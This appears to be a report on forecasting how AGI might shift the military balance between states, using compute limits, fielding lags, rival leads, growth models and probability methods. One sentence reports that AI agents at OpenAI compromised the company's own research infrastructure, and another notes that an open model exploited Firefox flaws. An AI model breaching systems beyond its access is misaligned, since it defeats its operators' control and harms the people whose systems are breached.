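| Weapons from new science | A lot | Many long chains of reasoning, plus simulations that need chips of their own |

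Bogaart and colleagues measured the cost of cyber attacks using GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. They report that it broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, identifying the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. Finding an unknown flaw in a guarded military network would presumably cost much more, but a government could easily afford to spend about $1 million on one target.

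Searching for submarines would be among the jobs that need the most computing power. The AI would have to process recordings from thousands of sensors day and night, and a pause could let a submarine slip away. Smaller specialised programs could do most of the first sorting, leaving the large model only the doubtful cases.

For the research route, extra copies may help less than their number suggests. Epoch AI's July 2026 work on parallelisation argues that progress could be limited by how well millions of virtual researchers can divide a problem and combine their results. If 200,000 copies would mostly duplicate each other's work on a new sonar, a navy that could run only 2,000 would lose less than the hundredfold difference implies.

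### Will efficiency soon lift the limit?

Many people who expect a fast military shift think that any shortage will be brief, because AI gets cheaper so quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given score on benchmarks falls five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate is even higher, at 13-fold. The time needed to make up a shortage is:

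years = log(copies needed ÷ copies available) / log(yearly growth in copies)

If a task needs 100 times as many copies of an AI system as the armed forces can run, and the number of copies the same budget buys grows 13-fold each year, the shortage lasts 1.8 years. With fivefold growth it lasts 2.9 years, which is still short compared with the time it takes to build a submarine.

This argument is strong for work that an existing model can already do, but weaker in other respects. Prices can fall because companies accept lower profits, which adds no computing power. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Li, 2026) directly measured the world's capacity to run agents and found slower growth than the price data suggest. If capacity grew 4.6 times a year and algorithms did not improve further, the shortage would last three years.

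Other users also take up the gains. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

The newest models are getting more expensive to run, by a factor of three to 18 a year according to Gundlach and colleagues. An outcome that needs only AGI at a fixed level of capability will soon be cheap to achieve. If an outcome needs the best available superintelligence, a shortage of computing power may delay it for years, because each better model is expensive to run at first.

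A forecaster can account for the shortage of computing power when estimating how long the research stage will take. Suppose a new sonar requires 12,000 copy-years of work, and the navy can run the equivalent of 2,000 copies. If that number doesn't grow, the research takes six years. If it rises to 10,000 after the first year, the research takes two years. If the navy could borrow enough chips to run 12,000 copies from the start, the research would take one year, provided the copies could divide the work and didn't have to wait for tests at sea.

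## Compare the leader's lag with its lead over the rival

A navy that borrowed enough chips to finish its sonar research in one year instead of six would gain little if its rival fielded the same sonar at the same time. The military balance shifts only while one side has a capability in the field and the other has neither that capability nor a counter to it. A forecaster therefore needs a fielding date for each state:

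length of the advantage = (rival's arrival date + rival's lag) − (leader's arrival date + leader's lag)

The leader here is the state that reaches the AI milestone first. If the answer is negative, the rival fields the capability first.

Suppose the leader reaches AGI in January 2030 and the rival in July 2030.

| Case | Leader's lag | Rival's lag | Leader fields | Rival fields | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
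| Equal lags | 5 years | 5 years | January 2035 | July 2035 | Leader, for 6 months |
| Quicker rival | 5 years | 3 years | January 2035 | July 2033 | Rival, for 18 months |

If the lags are equal, the six-month lead becomes a six-month advantage that begins five years after AGI. In the other case, the rival reaches AGI second but gets the weapon first because its testing, production or training takes two years less.

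When lags run to years, small differences between them can outweigh a lead of months. Suppose the two states' lags are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of one year. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of 1.4 years, so a state with a six-month lead has only a 64% chance of fielding first, compared with 92% for a state with a two-year lead. But if the lag is about three months, as it might be for a cyber operation, and varies by only a month, a six-month lead makes the leader almost certain to be first. A short lead is therefore a much bigger advantage on the software routes than on the hardware ones.

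Six months is long enough to win some wars, but the leader would have to recognise its advantage and decide to fight before it ended. The leader might also get several advantages in a row. If AI produced an important new weapon every four months and the leader fielded each one six months before the rival, the rival would always lack at least one of them.

### How far apart the best models are

Most of the public evidence on leads compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. In early December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model had first reached Kimi's score on an index that puts old and new models on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached it first,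 which put Kimi 93 days behind.

The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November. It grew by 29 days because no better open-weight model came out in that time, and it will drop again when one does. An average is therefore more informative than the figure for any one day. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months in early 2026.

The measured lag also depends on the test. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that on another index the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 and trailed only Claude Opus 5.5, which was about a month old. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so private tests are probably a better guide to performance on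 unfamiliar military work.

The gap is wider in cyber operations. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, British and American government testers examined an earlier Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, using tasks that included turning a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

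None of these figures directly measures America's lead over China. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind by Raschka's method, and that obviously doesn't put the United States six months behind itself. The figures also leave out whatever either country's companies haven't released. A rough correction is:

real lead = public gap + time the leader held its model back − time the rival held its model back

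If the public gap is three months, and the American company kept its model private for five months and the Chinese company kept its own private for one, the real lead is seven months. Nobody outside the companies knows how long they kept their models private. The gap between models also doesn't measure how many copies each country can run, and China has far fewer chips.

Even an accurate estimate of today's lead might not hold when AGI arrives. The same lead would also give a larger advantage if AI were improving faster, which is why Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of only months might be decisive. The formula gives how long an advantage lasts, and a forecaster has to judge its size separately.

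### When a lead grows instead of fading

Followers have usually caught up with leaders in past technologies because copying is easier than inventing. In RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the economist Sytsma models the conditions under which AGI would break this pattern. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, which differ mainly in how good their AI is (technology), how widely their economies use it (deployment), and how much hardware they have to run it.

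Each gap widens the others. Better AI gets used more, and that use produces experience that improves the AI. Both raise income, which pays for hardware that allows still more use. The follower counteracts this by copying technology, and the leader's deployment slows as it runs out of new uses or chips.

When hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start has ended, two equations describe the core of the model:

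yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

The number a is negative if copying erodes the leader's technology lead, and positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying. The number b is the strength of learning from use, and c is how strongly better AI increases use. The number d is always negative because followers catch up in deployment. If a is also negative, the gaps grow only when b × c is greater than a × d.

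Suppose both gaps start at ten points, and catching up would remove a fifth of each in a year, so a and d are both −0.2. If b and c are 0.1, each gap loses two points a year and regains one, so the lead fades. If b and c are 0.3, each gap loses two points and gains three, so the lead grows even though the follower keeps copying.

A hardware shortage slows the leader at first but can also protect its lead. The richer bloc can build more data centres, learn more from running its AI in them, and use the extra income to build even more.

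Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values, giving the leader a head start of three months to two years. The ranges below cover economies where investment responds quickly and ones where it responds slowly.

| Head start | Gap closes | Gap grows but stays below a hundredfold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 34–38% | 39–46% |
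| 6 months | 20–22% | 27–33% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 23–34% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 16–21% | 58–62% |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely but hardly changes the chance that the gap closes, which stays at about a fifth. In the simulations where the gap grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. The gap took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold in simulations with an intelligence explosion, and longer in those without one.

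These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, the parameter that determines whether technology reinforces itself, so they are not probabilities that a real country will pull ahead. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and five-eighths of that range is positive. That choice alone made technology self-reinforcing in about five-eighths of the simulations, and in this model the gap always grows when *a* is positive.

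The top of the range comes from an estimate that AI researchers could make software progress four times as fast. Sytsma assumed that half of this progress would matter to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader after copying. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the top of the range would be about 0.21, and only 41% of the range would be positive.

Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had self-reinforcing technology. Roughly 78% of the simulations with self-reinforcing technology reached that gap, compared with about 5% of those without it. A forecaster who thinks self-reinforcement has a 30% chance, and accepts everything else in the model, would expect a hundredfold gap about 27% of the time, instead of the 51% found across all the simulations. The result depends mostly on whether an intelligence explosion happens and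 how much of it leaks to the follower, which the simulations can't determine.

The model may also exaggerate the largest gaps, because it assumes that copying gets no easier as the follower falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if this assumption were relaxed, the gap would still become very large but would no longer grow without limit.

Income is also different from military power, and Sytsma explicitly doesn't claim that the richer bloc could coerce the other. If the leader had a hundred times the follower's income, it could spend ten times the follower's entire income on military hardware by using a tenth of its own. It could presumably build overwhelming conventional forces eventually. But it would still need time to design, test and produce them, and the follower would still have any nuclear weapons it had built before it fell behind.

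### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes a related argument without random simulations. Today's economies grow roughly exponentially, so if two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. In an industrial explosion, growth could keep accelerating, and the larger economy would accelerate sooner. The essay illustrates this with the formula:

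output after t years = Y / (1 − k × Y × t)

Y is the starting output and k sets the pace of growth. Suppose one economy starts at 2 and another at 1, and k is 0.05. After five years their outputs are 4 and 1.33, so the larger economy is three times the size of the other. After nine years it is 11 times the size. The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year ten, so it can describe growth only for a limited period, before physical limits apply. Forethought also concedes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

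Trade weakens the argument because the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow alone, the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to pull away. The United States and its allies together already have more than that. Forethought thinks AI could raise the United States' own share to about 70% if it gained as much as Britain did in the Industrial Revolution.

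No country makes everything it needs. If the United States were cut off from the Dutch company ASML, it would have to rediscover how to build the machines that print advanced chips. Forethought replies that a country growing fast enough could accept a large temporary loss, or separate from its trading partners gradually. That argument is reasonable if output doubles every few months, but much less so if the first doubling takes several years, as it does in Binder's model of automated industry.

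Forethought is most persuaded by the objection that technology spreads. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so an American AI might instruct German workers to build robots in German factories, and the robots would be in Germany from the start. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the others, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

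Excluding others could set a dangerous precedent too. If 51 equal partners outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to exclude anyone in the first place. But a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

Finally, a country might use a temporary lead to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a state that captured most of the rest could make its lead permanent. Forethought isn't sure that a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources. A military forecast should treat this scenario as a remote possibility.

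### Theft, imitation and countermeasures

A rival that steals the leader's model reaches AGI sooner. If it would have reached AGI six months after the leader but steals the model after one month, the lead falls to one month, though the rival would still need chips to run the model. Stealing a weapon design instead shortens the rival's lag, and could save years of research and testing.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects spying to become much harder once AI does the research, because no human will know the secrets and a human spy can't join a company made up of AIs. The commenter also thinks it won't be hard to stop the AIs from leaking. The first point is plausible, but in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents compromised the company's own research infrastructure, which is a reason to doubt the second. Even if laboratories kept their secrets, a rival could still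 learn from a drone that crashed in its territory.

Rivals can imitate a leader quickly by legal means. Forethought notes that when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, a published graph of how its performance rose with computing power helped others to reproduce the method. Rivals can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. American agencies and companies have accused Chinese developers of relying on it. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports Moonshot's reply that its Kimi K3 model improved because of original changes to its architecture. The article adds that K3.1 Pro improved again after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is evidence that Moonshot doesn't depend entirely on distillation, but the defences may not have blocked all of it, or the company could have collected outputs before they were strengthened.

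Countermeasures can end an advantage long before the rival has an equivalent weapon. The rival's side of the formula should therefore use the date of the matching capability or of an effective counter, whichever comes first. Suppose the leader fields submarine-hunting drones in January 2035, and the rival can't build its own until July 2040. If the rival fields effective acoustic decoys in March 2035, the advantage lasts two months instead of five and a half years.

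The leader's own lag gives the rival time to prepare. The rival could start work on decoys as soon as it noticed the leader's shipyards expanding, but it would get much less warning of a cyber operation.

### Preventive action

A rival that expects to fall behind may try to stop the leader. In the equal-lags case, it could attempt sabotage or an attack between 2030 and 2035, while its existing forces still matched the leader's. Forethought deliberately leaves such intervention out of its argument, and the commenter's claim that even a small country could outgrow the world applies only if nobody attacks that country or imposes a strong embargo on it.

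Sytsma took only the simulations that were heading for a hundredfold gap and tested policies a follower could adopt after the leader had become five times richer. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's chips and slows the expansion of its hardware. "Ecosystem containment" discourages other countries from using the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy prevented the hundredfold gap, from its weakest version to its strongest.

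| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 3–12% | 30–93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Under 1% | 10–19% |

Acting earlier helped, although even strong denial prevented only about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps when an intelligence explosion occurred. These figures may overstate what the follower could achieve, since a country with a fifth of its rival's income would struggle to control the world's chip supply. But a government that believed them would have a reason to act before it was sure the leader was pulling away.

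Sabotage that only delays a programme can still change the military result. If the rival delayed the leader's AGI by a year in the equal-lags case, the leader would field its weapon in January 2036, and the rival would have a six-month advantage from July 2035. If the leader instead delayed the rival by a year, its advantage would grow from six months to 18.

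## Combine arrival dates and lags into one probability forecast

The leader and rival in these examples reached AGI on known dates and fielded their weapons after known lags. In practice, a forecaster has ranges of possible AGI dates and lags, and wants to know how likely the military outcome is by a given year.

### Adding two uncertain quantities

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving in 2027, 30% in 2030, 20% in 2035 and 20% after 2045. The forecaster also gives the lag between AGI and a decisive military advantage a 25% chance of being two years, 50% five years and 25% 12 years. These figures are invented, but real ones would come from published AGI forecasts and from records of how long armed forces take to adopt software and field weapons. For now, the example assumes that the lag doesn't depend on when AGI arrives and that the advantage always follows eventually.

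To combine the two sets of probabilities, the forecaster multiplies the probability of each arrival date by the probability of each lag, then adds the products for all pairs that lead to the same year. This calculation is called convolution.

| AGI arrives | 2-year lag (25%) | 5-year lag (50%) | 12-year lag (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (30%) | 2029: 7.5% | 2032: 15% | 2039: 7.5% |
| 2030 (30%) | 2032: 7.5% | 2035: 15% | 2042: 7.5% |
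| 2035 (20%) | 2037: 5% | 2040: 10% | 2047: 5% |
| After 2045 (20%) | After 2047: 5% | After 2050: 10% | After 2057: 5% |

In three of the pairs, the military outcome occurs by 2032, and the probabilities of those pairs add up to 30%. Cumulative probabilities for other years can be calculated from the same table.

| By the end of | AGI has arrived | Military outcome has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 30% | 7.5% |
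| 2032 | 60% | 30% |
| 2035 | 80% | 45% |
| 2037 | 80% | 50% |
| 2040 | 80% | 67.5% |

The outcome doesn't reach a 50% chance until 2037, two years later than the date found by adding the median lag of five years to the median arrival date of 2030. Its chance of happening by 2035 is only 45%. The combined median is later because the latest dates and longest lags are much further from their medians than the earliest dates and shortest lags are. Averages can be added, but this forecast has no average unless the forecaster specifies how long after 2045 the late arrivals come.

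The same thing happens in real forecasts. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, most of them current or former officials. The median date for AGI was 2032 and the median gap between AGI and superintelligence was five years, but the median date for superintelligence was 2038, a year later than the sum of those medians. Twenty respondents said superintelligence would never follow. If the 2038 median leaves them out, the date by which half of all respondents expect superintelligence is later than 2038.

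### Simulation

A table is enough for 12 combinations. A forecast with monthly dates, several stages and a rival has far too many, so forecasters use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws the inputs at random many times:

1. Draw an arrival date for AGI.
2. Draw a lag from the probabilities that apply to that arrival date.
3. Draw whether the military outcome follows at all.
4. If it does, add the lag to the arrival date and record the year.
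5. Repeat 10,000 times.
6. For each year, count the share of runs in which the outcome has happened.

If the inputs imply a probability of 30%, an estimate from 10,000 runs will usually be within one percentage point of it. This random error is much smaller than the forecaster's uncertainty about the inputs.

The simulation also works with ranges. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked each respondent for the dates by which they thought AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. They fitted a curve to each person's answers that could extend further on the late side than on the early side. They then repeatedly picked a respondent at random and drew a year from that person's curve, redrawing any year before 2026. This method preserves the disagreement between respondents, which an average of their medians would hide.

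To include a rival, the forecaster can also draw the rival's arrival date and lag in each run, and count only the runs in which the leader's advantage lasts long enough to matter.

### When the lag depends on the arrival date

The first table used the same lags whenever AGI arrived. Suppose instead that AGI in 2027 would catch the armed forces unprepared, so that the chances of the three lags became 10%, 40% and 50%. If the other arrival dates keep their old lags, the calculation for 2032 becomes:

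30% × (10% + 40%) + 30% × 25% = 22.5%

The chance of a military-balance shift by 2032 has fallen from 30% to 22.5%, and the median date has moved from 2037 to 2039, although the AGI forecast hasn't changed.

This kind of dependence is likely because in 2027 a state would have fewer chips for running AI, fewer capable robots and fewer officers who had worked with AI than in 2035. It would also have had less time to budget for new weapons.

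But early arrival could also shorten the lag. If AGI arrived in 2027, AI research would probably be speeding up, and that acceleration could soon bring superintelligence and faster weapon design. If arrival in 2027 changed the chances of the three lags to 50%, 40% and 10%, the chance of the military outcome by 2032 would be 34.5%. This effect should be stronger for cyber operations, which need little preparation outside the data centre. For warships and other large weapons, unprepared factories and test ranges seem likely to matter more.

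A forecaster can preserve some of the dependence by taking several dates from one model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts both when AI will fully automate coding and when superintelligence will arrive. If the forecaster keeps the two dates from each simulated future together, each automation date stays matched with the takeoff speed that followed it. Drawing the dates separately from published summaries would lose that link.

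Another method is to ask experts the same question about different futures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress was slow until 2030, and a 5% chance if it was rapid. Forecasters could ask about military lags in the same way.

### The chance that the outcome never follows

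So far the military advantage has always followed AGI eventually. But nuclear deterrence might hold, or the rival might keep pace. If the advantage has only a 40% chance of ever following, whatever the arrival date and lag, the chance by 2032 in the original example falls to:

30% × 40% = 12%

The running total now never passes 40%, so the forecast has no median date. The forecaster should report a 40% chance that AGI ever leads to the advantage, and a median date of 2037 if it does. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel reported its AGI forecast in the same two parts.

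Estimating the 40% requires care, because the obstacles are related. Suppose the rival has a 50% chance of falling behind, and the leader has a 50% chance of overcoming the rival's nuclear deterrent. Multiplying these gives 25%. But a rival that had fallen behind would also be worse at hiding its missiles. If the leader's chance of overcoming the deterrent rises to 80% in that case, the chance of both is 40%. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps have gone the leader's way. Ignoring this when multiplying many steps can make the final probability far too low.

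For an advantage that includes a disarming strike, 40% is a high estimate, because many unproven sensors would have to work together. Using 5% instead, the chance by 2032 would be 1.5%. A forecaster who wants to predict a political result, such as the rival giving up territory, should use an even lower number because of the limits on military power that Weisiger describes.

### Several routes to the same outcome

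Cyber operations, autonomous drones and new weapons might each be enough to produce the outcome. The earliest success then sets the date, so adding routes raises the chance. Suppose each of the three has the lags in the worked example, which gives each a 30% chance of success by 2032 if we again ignore the chance that the outcome never follows. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

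1 − (1 − 0.3)³ = 66%

This can't be right, because every route depends on AGI, which has only a 60% chance of arriving by 2032. The forecaster has to combine the routes separately for each arrival date.

| AGI arrives | One route succeeds by 2032 | At least one of three succeeds by 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 (30%) | 75% | 98% |
| 2030 (30%) | 25% | 58% |
| Later (40%) | 0% | 0% |
| **All dates together** | **30%** | **47%** |

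Even 47% is probably too high, since it is correct only if the three lags are independent once AGI has arrived. A single shortage of testers or budget dispute could delay every route. If the lags always rose and fell together, the chance would be 30%, the same as with one route.

The routes can also share obstacles. If nuclear deterrence has a 60% chance of blocking all three at once, the 47% falls to 19%. If each route instead had an independent 60% chance of failing, the result would be 28%. The 19% figure is more plausible for a decisive advantage, because a rival with a secure nuclear force could resist coercion whichever route the leader took.

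The error reverses, making the forecast too low, when a plan needs all the routes to succeed, as Pimpale's plan for a disarming strike does. Multiplying three 30% chances gives 2.7%, but calculating by arrival date gives 13%, because an early AGI would help all three routes. A simulation should draw one arrival date per run and use it for every route.

### Short-lag and long-lag assumptions

The next table keeps the original arrival dates, with one route and lags that don't depend on when AGI arrives. It changes only the lags and the chance that the outcome ever follows.

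| | Short-lag set | Worked example | Long-lag set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lags, with chances of 25%, 50% and 25% | 1, 3 and 6 years | 2, 5 and 12 years | 5, 12 and 20 years |
| Chance that the outcome ever follows | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Outcome by 2030 | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Outcome by 2035 | 42% | 18% | 1.5% |
| Outcome by 2040 | 60% | 27% | 3.5% |

Two people with the same AGI forecast can therefore assign probabilities to the military outcome by 2035 that differ by a factor of 28. Shorter lags account for a factor of 3.5, and the higher chance that the outcome follows AGI accounts for a factor of eight.

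The forecaster can find the most important input by starting from the worked example's 18% and changing one input at a time. An early forecast of arrival dates might give the four periods probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, and a late one might give them 5%, 20%, 25% and 50%.

| Input changed | Lowest result for 2035 | Highest result for 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the outcome ever follows (10% or 80%) | 4.5% | 36% |
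| Arrival dates (late or early) | 7.5% | 24% |
| Lags (long or short) | 6% | 21% |

With these ranges, the forecast depends most on the chance that the outcome ever follows AGI. A defence ministry with money for one more study would probably learn more from studying whether its rival's nuclear deterrent could survive than from commissioning another AGI forecast.

The ranking depends on the year and on how widely the forecaster varies each input. For 2030, the lags matter most, because changing them alone moves the result between 0% and 9%. By 2055, even a 20-year lag would have ended for every arrival up to 2035, so the length of the lag would affect only the futures in which AGI came after 2045. A fair comparison varies each input over a range about equally likely to contain the truth, such as the 10th to the 90th percentile.

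The assumptions behind an input forecast can matter as much as the forecast itself. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its authors' previous model did. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before then.

Probabilities can be very uncertain too. *USG Role in Advanced AI Development*, a report of forecasts about the American government's part in building advanced AI, gives a central forecast of 34% with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. If the chance that a military advantage ever follows had the same central estimate and interval, the 2035 forecast would be about 15%, but could reasonably be anywhere from 5% to 27%.

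### Drawing lag ranges from cases and experts

A forecaster can start with past programmes that resemble the planned one, measure each from the same starting point to the same outcome, and sort them by length. The list has to include unfinished programmes. Suppose three programmes took three, five and six years, and two others are still unfinished after eight. The median of the finished programmes is five years, but the median of the whole list is six, because both unfinished programmes will take more than eight.

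Sarma and colleagues, however, warn against assuming that past gaps between a capability and its deployment will hold for AI. The forecaster should therefore adjust each stage of the historical cases for the work that AI could speed up, and widen the range.

Expert judgement can fill some of the gaps in the record. A good question has experts assume that the milestone has arrived, so that their doubts about AGI don't affect their answers about the lag. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence existed, then asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass people within two years and within 30. The median answers were 10% and 75%. If the chance rose evenly between those points, the median gap between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence would be about 19 years, almost four times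 the gap the national security practitioners gave in 2026.

The choice of experts makes a big difference. The median probability of superintelligence within 30 years was 90% in one of Müller and Bostrom's four groups and 50% in another. Experts also make mistakes with percentiles. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 19 respondents gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 50% date later than their 90% date. Two had reversed the labels, and the researchers dropped the early and late dates of the other 17.

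For *Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies on International Stability*, 30 experts forecast how 12 technologies would develop in the United States, Russia and China until 2040. Forecasters could ask a similar panel how long each country would take to turn a defined AI capability into a fielded weapon.

If past cases suggest a lag of 12 years and experts suggest five, the simulation should draw from both, with a weight on each source. With equal weights, about half the runs would use lags from the historical range and half would use the experts' shorter ones. Averaging the two estimates would instead give 8.5 years, a lag that neither source supports.

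Interviews can also identify events that would change a forecast. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find 75 questions whose answers would shift their views about the risk of extinction from AI. For military lags, one such question might be whether a navy will track all of a rival's missile submarines for a month by 2030. Suppose a forecaster gives this a 25% chance and would raise the chance of a decisive advantage from 40% to 60% if it happened. If it doesn't happen, the forecaster has to lower the chance to about 33%, so that the weighted average of the two cases is still 40%.

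Sarma and colleagues recommend making forecasts conditional on decisions as well. A minister who hears that a military shift has a 20% chance doesn't learn whether any policy would change that chance. The forecaster could run the simulation once with the current testing budget and once with double the budget, and report both results.

### Published forecasts that assume AGI has arrived

Very few published forecasts give the probability of a military outcome after AGI. The closest are in Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions about the world five years after AGI arrives. Unless otherwise stated, forecasters assume that AGI hasn't caused human extinction.

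| Five years after AGI | Probability | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence no longer holds | 30% | October 2025 |
| There has been a third world war | 8% | October 2025 |
| An AI company is a military power | 6% | November 2025 |

The 30% comes from 34 people who answered will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (2024). The worked example happens to give the same figure for a decisive advantage, by multiplying a 75% chance that the lag is five years or less by a 40% chance that the outcome follows. These are different outcomes, because deterrence could fail for both sides at once, which would be extremely dangerous but wouldn't give either an advantage.

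The 30% also assumes that AGI arrives, so it is not the chance that deterrence will fail by a given year. If AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, the forecast implies an 18% chance that AGI arrives by then and deterrence has failed five years later. Another weakness is that the question closes at the start of 2036, before the five years are over if AGI arrives after 2030.

Thirty-four people is a small group, and such forecasts can move a lot. In January 2025, Metaculus reported a 10% probability for will_aldred's question *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024), with a range from 5% to 26%. By November 2025, the probability was 6%.

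Other surveys cover related questions but don't estimate when a military outcome will occur. In a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 76% of the practitioners who answered the nuclear questions expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, but an effect could be small or even stabilising. CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* surveyed more than 350 experts on how concentrated AI capabilities would be in 2035 and how coherent the rules governing AI would be. The answers could help a forecaster estimate whether a rival will keep pace, but not how long it takes to field a weapon.

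In *USG Role in Advanced AI Development*, forecasters gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control the first AI of the kind they considered, if a project led by the American government built it. A simulation could use a very short access lag in runs where those agencies are in control and a longer one where a civilian agency or a company is.

### Mistakes to look for in a finished forecast

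Forecasting a single date is the easiest mistake to spot. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reports that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date passed three weeks ago, and the forecast was wrong. Defence papers use single dates too. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Exploring the Future Operating Environment 2035-50* (2024) cites a forecast that a stronger form of AGI will arrive in 2032, within 4.3 years of a weak one. A planner also needs to know how likely it is to arrive in other years, such as 2028 or 2045.

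Double-counted speed-ups are harder to see, because each step can look reasonable. Suppose the lags of two, five and 12 years already assume that AI makes design and testing faster. A second analyst, unaware of this, halves them to allow for AI. The probability by 2033 then rises from 30% to 52.5%, before accounting for the chance that the outcome never follows. The forecaster can prevent this by stating next to each lag which speed-ups it already includes.

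Starting a lag at the wrong milestone can distort the forecast even more. Suppose the same lags measured time from superintelligence, but the forecaster added them to the dates for AGI. If superintelligence comes two years after AGI, the chance of the military outcome by 2032 is 7.5%, not the 30% the forecaster calculated. With the five-year gap from the survey of practitioners, the chance is zero, because even if AGI arrives in 2027, adding that gap and the shortest lag puts the outcome in 2034.
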